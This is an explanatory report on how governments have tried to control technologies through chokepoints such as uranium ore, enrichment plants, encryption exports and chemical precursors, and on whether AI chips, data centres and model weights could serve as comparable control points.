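# Technical control points in past technologies, and whether AI has comparable ones

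## What makes a technology controllable at a technical point

A technical control point, or chokepoint, is an input, machine, facility or step that a technology needs and that someone can watch, count or withhold. Governments have looked for such points in weapons, factory equipment and software since the end of the Second World War, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022, for example, American export rules have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Whether a technology has a usable control point depends largely on how the technology is made.

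Nuclear weapons and encryption software are near opposite ends of the range of controllability. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten states that have ever built or acquired them, though dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. A bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is very hard to make. Secrecy about bomb design does not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, because design information is easy to copy and pass on, and states that have it often still cannot build a bomb, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, citing the historical literature.

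Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them. Before the 1970s it was in effect a government monopoly in the United States. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, and commercial demand followed. For about two decades the American government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Vermeer thinks the restrictions very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the motivated users who most worried the security agencies got it anyway. The government largely dismantled the rules within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them.

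### Seeing, slowing and stopping

Whoever holds a control point can use it to monitor who is doing what, to slow them down, or to stop them. A seller who records its customers can tell an inspector who is buying, even if it refuses no one. To slow a buyer down, a control only has to make the alternatives more expensive or slower to obtain. Stopping a buyer requires that there are no alternatives, or that every other supplier also refuses to sell.

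Sastry and colleagues similarly divide control over computing power into visibility, allocation (steering resources towards some projects and away from others, which can include slowing the whole field) and enforcement. They also suggest that such controls may affect when a capability reaches people, and which people, more than whether it ever does. If so, a control that stops no one from eventually getting a capability may still be useful, provided somebody makes use of the delay.

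*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a well-known international relations paper, distinguishes between watching and stopping what moves through the networks that carry the world's money and information. A few hubs tend to end up with most of the traffic in such networks, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it. The paper calls this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

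Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. Banks set it up in the 1970s to replace telegrams and telex, which were slow and insecure, and its usefulness to governments was a by-product. It served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT both to monitor others and to exclude them. The internet also has hubs, with roughly 300 cables carrying 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. Washington could oblige American firms to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion. Both networks had physical chokepoints, but the law gave governments different powers over them. Farrell and Newman's theory therefore also requires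 that a state have jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use it.

The theory applies only partly to technology control. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2021) defines the idea as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, whereas a government that withholds bomb material usually just wants to prevent a bomb. Farrell and Newman also exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and their claim that hubs endure covers only the short to medium term. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless.

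### Six properties of a control point

Sastry and colleagues explain why governments might regulate AI through computing power, or "compute", rather than through AI's other ingredients. They say that compute is important to the most capable AI systems, and they name four properties that make regulating it feasible: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Importance can be counted as a fifth property, and separability added as a sixth because several historical cases depend on it. Each of the six gives a question to ask about any control point.

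- Necessary: can anyone make the product without it? Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
- Detectable: can outsiders notice that someone has it or is using it? A large data centre draws megawatts of power and usually shows up on satellite images, while a program on a laptop does neither.
- Excludable: can its holder keep it from someone who wants it? The owner of a chip can unplug it, but the author of a published paper cannot take back the copies.
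- Measurable: can an inspector put a number on it? Uranium has a level of enrichment and a chip has a speed, while scientific talent has no good unit.
- Concentrated: do only a few suppliers make it? One company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.
- Separable: can a government restrict it without much harm to legitimate users? A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, an example from War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and so it does badly here.

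Which properties matter most depends on the purpose of the control. Monitoring a technology depends mostly on detectability and measurement. Stopping it depends on necessity and excludability. If a substitute exists, users can switch to it, so controlling the original item will not stop them, even if that item has all the other properties. Concentration helps for every purpose, since a government can inspect or persuade three suppliers more easily than three hundred.

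*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) divides separability into two parts for "dual-use" technologies, those with both peaceful and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Where the two versions look alike, states that want to verify an agreement need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Poor separability therefore means that a ban would hit legitimate users and that inspectors cannot judge a building from the outside. Biotechnology has both problems. War on the Rocks gives this as one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, along with political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

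AI chips looked fairly separable from other high-end chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They estimate that chips for AI data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones and games consoles. They warn that this may not last, because no basic technical barrier prevents someone from linking many gaming chips together to train a model, with some loss of performance.

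That warning also applies to the other properties. A substitute can appear, a second supplier can enter the market, or a process can shrink until it fits in an ordinary building. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards. It finds that few agreements escaped violation, and that some worked only until technology or politics changed and then collapsed. Agreements between states are a broader subject than technical control points, but control points can also stop working over time. Each case study should therefore ask, in addition to the six questions, how long the control point lasted and what ended it.

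### Physical and nonphysical assets

Vermeer compared how governments and scientists handled nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One of his main findings is that nonphysical assets are far harder to control than physical ones. Secrecy rules and intellectual property law can help but are seldom enough alone, and the systems that worked focused on physical assets. Nuclear policy is the clearest example. The United States guarded its weapons secrets closely, but any leak was irreversible, and a determined country could learn the same things through its own research. Governments that wanted to limit the spread of the bomb put their main effort into controlling fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

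He says that all four technologies except encryption had physical assets that someone could control. The Internet is a mixed case. Its standards and software spread freely, and governments that gained some control over it did so through the equipment it runs on.

Whether a technology is physical does not fully explain whether it can be controlled. Genetic engineering always involves something physical, such as cell cultures or human subjects, and strict laws govern the work. Yet in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, in breach of his own country's regulations and with the knowledge of other researchers who did not stop him. Encryption controls also failed for reasons other than the ease of copying software. Vermeer puts much weight on the collapse of an early understanding between the security agencies, academia and business, and American free-speech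 law made it doubtful whether the government could restrict the publication of code. With only four technologies, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much physicality contributed to each outcome. But the ease of copying something that isn't physical is a plausible reason the encryption controls failed so badly, and the distinction matters for AI, which has both physical and informational assets.

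### How developers make an AI model

Current AI systems rest on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions containing adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers first decide on the network's design, such as how many layers of calculation it has, and gather data, much of it text and images from the internet. Then they train the network. For a language model, a training program feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The algorithms are the instructions for this procedure, and the chips carry out the arithmetic. Training runs are usually measured by the number of operations they take, in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers).

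The amount of compute matters because performance on the training task has improved quite smoothly as developers added computing power, data and weights. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from spending more and using more chips. This supports calling compute necessary for the most capable general systems of any given moment. The case is weaker for narrow systems, such as models trained on biological data, which can be both dangerous and cheap to train. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

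Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips with very fast connections between them, so developers do it in large data centres. They usually then refine the model with further, much cheaper training. The result is one or more files containing the weights. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in questions or other data, a step called inference. Serving millions of users takes a lot of hardware, and inference accounts for most AI computing. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, perhaps a few dozen by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate.

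They also rated the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on their four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

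These ratings are judgements by people who were making a case for compute and chose the properties with it in mind, so compute's top rating on every property is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasons behind the ratings are easy to check, though. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once they are public. Skilled people are hard to count, and a free society has good reasons not to control where they work or what they think about.

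That leaves three candidate control points for AI: the chips and the machines that make them, the data centres where developers gather chips for large training runs, and the model weights, which a government can try to keep from spreading. The weights are an odd candidate because they are as easy to copy as any other file, but few organisations can produce the most capable models, so few have the weights at first. Losing the weights is worse than losing a bomb design, because someone who steals a design still needs fissile material, whereas someone who obtains the weights can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

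### The choice of cases

The historical evidence in the following sections comes from nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, machine tools and supercomputers, synthetic DNA, and encryption software. In each case, someone tried to control the technology through a particular material, machine, service or product. These control points range from a heavy metal to a piece of text, with results from decades of restraint to near failure. Vermeer likewise chose four technologies that differed in important ways and that influential people were already proposing as models for AI. He concludes that none of them is a perfect analogue.

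Five cases cannot prove a general law. They leave out technologies that nobody tried to control, including any that would have been easy to control. The six properties also tend to occur together, as they do in fissile material, so it is hard to tell which of them made control possible. Politics varied from case to case along with the engineering, and a control may have held because the great powers wanted it to, where a less popular control on the same technology would have failed. The cases can show how a particular control worked in practice and which property was lost first when it stopped working.

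## Nuclear weapons: uranium ore, enrichment and plutonium

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Countries have built their bombs around two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 is a rare form of natural uranium, and reactors make plutonium from the common form, uranium-238, so every bomb programme starts with uranium ore. Governments first tried to keep the bomb from spreading by buying the ore. When that failed, they tried to control the plants that turn ore into fissile material.

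### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, had his staff investigate where the world's uranium was. They reviewed tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights to uranium and to thorium, a metal that reactors can also turn into fissile material. The next year Belgium granted it the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to withhold their supplies from the Soviet Union.

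Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a secret letter to the Secretary of War, estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of output from the countries then producing uranium. But Sweden held 40 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine commercially. The Trust's countries held only 35 percent of the poor deposits that could be developed over ten years or more if cost were no object, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but he considered Russian ore far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

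The 97 percent figure also reflected a time when there was barely a market for uranium. Before the war, its main industrial use was as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most thought it rare. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the search after the war showed it to be reasonably plentiful.

Soviet geologists had been looking for uranium for decades, with poor results. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes scattered, low-grade deposits in Central Asia and a national stock of 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police then took over the mines and worked them with prisoners, but in spring 1945 they counted only 430 tons of available ore. The shortage eased when the Red Army occupied areas with better deposits. Soviet officials began negotiating over the Czechoslovak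 mine at Jáchymov in August 1945 and had a treaty by the end of the year, according to a Historical Association account. The Soviet zone of Germany supplied more ore. Groves's letter of December 1945 does not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany. By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment.

Groves expected the Soviets to take a long time to build a bomb. In September 1945 he told the War Department that they would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and in November he told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. Industrialists who had built the American plants encouraged this view. According to War on the Rocks, a Union Carbide executive thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop the fine barriers used at one enrichment plant. Most physicists guessed that the whole job would take about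 five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The ore monopoly did slow the Soviet programme. Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the factors that most slowed the Soviet builders, and Mellor says it stalled the programme in the first years after the war, but neither estimates the length of the delay. Groves had not counted on Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to spend almost any amount on uranium. A monopoly on the cheap ore therefore gave little control over the Soviet programme.

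### Enrichment and plutonium

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Many countries have uranium ore, but natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90 percent that weapons usually use.

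Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant has to exploit the difference in their weights, which is little more than 1 percent. Each separating device therefore achieves very little, and the plant must repeat the step many times. The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped a uranium gas through more than five million barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly more often. It employed 12,000 people at its peak. By 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to the physicist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

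The plutonium route avoids enrichment because some types of reactor can make plutonium from natural uranium. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two. This step is called reprocessing, and the spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding.

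Reactors are also hard to hide because they have to release a lot of heat. As a rule of thumb, a suitable reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. To make that much in a year, a reactor would have to produce at least 22 megawatts of heat without a break.

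### How much work a bomb takes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting a plant has done. A plant takes in feed and divides it into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and a waste stream called tails, which is poorer. If *F*, *P* and *W* are the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the feed required is

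$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P$$

and the separative work is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The function *V* gives each stream a value based on how far it is from an even mixture. The work is the value that leaves the plant minus the value that enters it.

Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, takes 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units (SWU).

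The IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth of material, the "significant quantity", is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At 90 percent enrichment, that means 27.8 kilograms of uranium metal, which requires about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) and six tonnes of natural uranium. The world now mines tens of thousands of tonnes a year, which is one reason ore no longer works as a control point. A plant can also use more ore to reduce the enrichment work. If it leaves 0.5 percent uranium-235 in its tails, the depleted uranium left over, it needs nearly twice as much natural uranium but a fifth less work.

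Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. A simple centrifuge does about one SWU a year. At that rate, producing one significant quantity takes 5,360 centrifuges running for a year, or half as many running for two. With centrifuges that do five SWU a year, it takes about 1,070 running for a year.

Much of this effort comes early, because the plant has to process so much material when uranium-235 is scarce. The same formula, with tails of 0.3 percent throughout, gives the work still needed from different starting levels of enrichment.

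| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | SWU still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | 0% |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 670 kg | 1,810 | 66% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 4 percent for reactor fuel thus takes about two thirds of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent for a bomb. The share rises to about three quarters if the second stage strips its tails only to the natural level and sends them back to the start. A year's fuel for one large power reactor, perhaps 20 tonnes at 4 percent, takes more than 100,000 SWU. With the same amount of work, the plant that makes it could produce enough 90 percent uranium for nearly 20 bombs. Inspectors have to check what goes into such a plant and what comes out, because they cannot tell from its size or its machines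 whether it is making fuel or bomb material.

### How enrichment became smaller

The centrifuge spread partly through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who developed an efficient design while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, as Wood and colleagues recount. His machines led to new centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

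According to Kemp, by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would produce one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and, in 2014, might cost as little as $20 million. It would be far smaller than the earlier 44-acre factory, and an intelligence agency could easily miss it.

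Newer enrichment methods do not always lead to smaller plants. Acton reports in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States Enrichment Corporation abandoned an American project to enrich uranium with lasers after 27 years and more than $2 billion. General Electric bought the rights to a different laser process in 2006. If such a process ever becomes cheap and compact, controls designed for centrifuges will leave much of it uncovered.

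### Safeguards and supplier lists

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. These work like a financial audit. The state measures its nuclear material and reports what it has and what moves between sites. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the state's records, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a plant received more uranium-235 than it can show in its product, tails and waste, the state has to explain the difference.

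To audit nuclear material, inspectors also need to know how a facility works. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, states that Iran must give the agency accounting reports, design information on its facilities, and access to check both. The original rules required a state to describe a new facility about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the current rules require a description as soon as the state decides to build.

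For many years inspectors mostly saw what states chose to declare. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk that it applies only in the 140 states that have accepted it.

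Supplier controls are supposed to prevent a country from buying a plant it could then hide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids exports of nuclear material, and of equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material will be under safeguards. A group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to agree on what that covered. In 1974 it published a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the safeguards requirement. India exploded a nuclear device the same year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are stricter and include restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even under safeguards. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member enforces them through its own export law.

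Export controls also cover centrifuge parts and materials. A complete centrifuge has no common use besides enrichment, but many of the things needed to build and run one do. Some rotors are made of maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy that aerospace firms also buy. Centrifuge plants also need vacuum pumps, pressure gauges and electronic drives of kinds found in ordinary factories. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for such dual-use goods, with technical thresholds above which an exporter needs a licence. These controls are the hardest to enforce, since customs officers must work out whether a buyer wants a pump for a weapons programme or for ordinary industry, and a smuggler can divide an order among several companies or send it through a third country. Photographs of Iran's centrifuge plant have shown pressure gauges made by a foreign commercial manufacturer.

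### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq prompted the 1992 list. It was a member of the treaty and inspectors visited its declared facilities, yet after the 1991 Gulf War they found that it had been building calutrons. These machines sort uranium atoms by bending a beam of them in a magnetic field. The Manhattan Project had used them at Oak Ridge, but the United States gave them up soon afterwards because they needed so much labour and electricity. Much of the technology had been published, and the supplier lists barely covered it because nobody expected a country to want it. By the time of the war, Iraq had made only small amounts of partly enriched uranium, far less than a bomb needs.

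Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the controls from inside the industry. He worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme. From the 1980s his network sold Iran, Libya and North Korea designs, parts and whole machines that no government would export to them. It had some components made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But its shipments could be traced, and in October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya, which had got few centrifuges to work, gave up its programme two months later.

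North Korea used plutonium from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it needed no enrichment plant, and North Korea built its own reprocessing facility. In 1992 IAEA samples showed that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had admitted. This accounting exposed the discrepancy but gave the agency no power to make North Korea comply. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor for eight years. After it collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had been photographing for decades.

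### Iran

Iran shows what inspectors can measure while they have access and how quickly they can lose that access. Until June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when Israel, followed by the United States, began bombing the facilities on 13 June. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, all but 8 kilograms of which the agency had verified. By the significant-quantity measure, that material is enough for ten weapons.

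No other country has enriched uranium to this level without making nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and Iran says its programme is peaceful. But based on the figures in the table, a thousand simple centrifuges could turn 42 kilograms of this material into enough 90 percent enriched uranium for a bomb in less than seven weeks.

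The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what became of the uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a little over 200 kilograms of the 60 percent material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. That would be nearly five significant quantities. The agency has watched vehicles at the tunnel entrance on commercial satellite images, but it cannot tell from the images what is in a container.

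Inspectors have also lost track of Iran's centrifuges. A 2015 agreement with the major powers had let them monitor the number of machines and parts, but it collapsed after President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack. LBC's *Nuclear watchdog 'increasingly concerned' about underground Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

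The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In a November report, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that the declared material had been diverted (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor twice in three months, but Iran ruled out regular monitoring under present circumstances. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and pressed it to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

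So far the attacks have set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and not even Israel alleges that it is enriching now. They have also left outsiders knowing much less about the material that matters most, the uranium already enriched to 60 percent. It is compact, gives off little radiation and can be enriched to weapons grade with few centrifuges, so it is much harder to monitor once it has left the plant that made it.

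### Kemp's argument that technical controls no longer work

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and declassified American and British government studies. The 1960s machine required advanced engineering when it was new, but ordinary manufacturing can now produce it. Because a centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, he concludes that institutions built around technology will be inadequate and that policy should focus again on why states want the bomb.

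In an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but running a research and development programme remains difficult. He thought Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed at this because of their own politics and bureaucracy, and he accepted that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. On his view, supply controls therefore still have some use against badly run states and can delay others.

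Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, praised the research and thought the conclusion deserved wide debate, but doubted that one article would settle a question that has divided American specialists since 1945. One objection to Kemp is that the four countries that have caused most alarm all took outside help, which is odd if almost any state can build a basic centrifuge. Pakistan's centrifuges came from Dutch designs, and those of Libya, Iran and North Korea came from Pakistan. Kemp could answer that they took help because it was available and would have managed without it, only more slowly. Sweden and Italy, for example, developed centrifuges themselves. But they were industrial countries, so their success is weaker evidence of what Libya could have done.

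Supply controls also reveal buyers. A country that has to buy parts abroad may approach a company that reports it, or have a shipment seized, as Libya did. This benefit shrinks as more countries become able to make every part themselves. Kemp's argument is persuasive for a competent state that is willing to wait, but controls on parts may still determine whether a hurried or disorganised state's programme works before someone discovers it.

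### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four eventually did. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, had the industry and the scientists to build them, so being denied technology is a poor explanation of why they stopped.

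Robichaud thinks most states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. He gives much of the credit to alliances. After India's 1974 test, the United States renewed its promises to protect allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Sanctions and military threats gave other states further reasons not to pursue the bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud suspects that the belief that respectable countries do not acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these influences. About two dozen countries still keep some of the capability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge.

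Kemp's explanation is similar. Most states that could build a bomb appear satisfied with knowing that they could, and prefer good economic and security relations to an arsenal. The difficult cases are states that have few such relations to lose or that think their existence is at stake.

The technical controls still mattered. A state can more easily do without the bomb if it believes its neighbours are doing the same, and inspectors can support that belief because they can weigh fissile material. Sanctions and air strikes also need targets, which large reactors provide. Technical obstacles delay programmes as well, and governments can fall or change their minds in the meantime. But the obstacles alone never stopped a capable state that was determined to build the bomb and accept the consequences. They seem to have mattered most for countries such as Libya and Iraq, which wanted the bomb,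 had few allies to restrain them and found the engineering hard. Historians cannot rerun the period without the controls, so how much the controls contributed is a matter of judgement.

### Rating on the six properties

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which a country can make by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. The ratings below are judgements, and they differ a good deal between the two methods.

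| Property | Uranium ore | Plutonium production | Centrifuge enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | High | Medium: enrichment can replace it | Medium: plutonium can replace it |
| Detectable | Medium: mines are visible, but nobody knew all the deposits | High: reactors give off a lot of heat | Low: a small plant fits in an ordinary building |
| Excludable | High in 1945, low by 1948 | Medium | Medium in the 1970s, lower now |
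| Measurable | Medium | High with access | High with access, very low without |
| Concentrated | High in 1945, low later | Medium | Medium: few commercial suppliers, many possible builders |
| Separable | High in 1945, low once power reactors needed uranium | Medium: most power reactors do not need reprocessing | Low: the same machines make reactor fuel |

Control of uranium ore lasted about four years, until Soviet mining and deposits in occupied territory supplied enough. Excludability and concentration were the first properties to be lost. Enrichment remained difficult for longer, but centrifuges made it harder to detect, and the spread of industrial skill later made it harder to withhold. Nuclear weapons still require fissile material.

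## Chemical weapons: precursor chemicals and the plants that make them

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxicity of a substance rather than through blast or heat. Armies have mostly used agents such as mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin, which factories make from other chemicals called precursors. No single material is essential to all chemical weapons in the way that uranium or plutonium is essential to a nuclear programme. Each agent has its own precursors, often with some choice between them, and ordinary industry buys many of the same chemicals. The control point is therefore a long list of chemicals and the plants that make or use them. The *Handbook on Chemicals* distributed by India's national authority, NACWC, identifies 2,236 listed chemicals that governments declared between 1997 and 2023.

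Thiodiglycol is a typical entry. Manufacturers use it as a solvent in inks and textile dyes, and it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. The chemical is the same for both uses, so sellers have to judge an order by its size and by what they know about the buyer.

### How Iraq bought its precursors

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was using mustard gas by 1983 and nerve agents by 1984. Iraq's chemical industry could not yet make the precursors, so the country bought them abroad through the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. This cover was believable because some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents. In 1983 a Dutch trading company obtained 500 tonnes of the precursor thiodiglycol for Iraq from the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American oil company. West German firms supplied much of the equipment for Iraq's main production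 complex, near Samarra.

In March 1984, United Nations investigators confirmed chemical weapons attacks on Iranian troops. The United States and several European governments then began to require export licences for some precursors, and Iraq relied more on middlemen. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol between 1984 and 1988, some of it made in the United States. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons at Halabja. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Iraq later declared that it had made about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents in all. By the end of the 1980s, it was also building plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors.

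### The Australia Group

Each government controlled different chemicals, so Iraq could buy a precursor from a country that didn't control it. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985, at Australia's suggestion, to align their control lists. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Its common list covers more than 80 precursors, and other lists cover biological agents and dual-use equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels and pumps.

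Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group is voluntary and works through each member's own export licences. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot just go to another member. China and Russia, which have large chemical industries, do not belong to the group. Export lists also have no effect on buyers who can get what they need in their own country.

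### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. It forbids them to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

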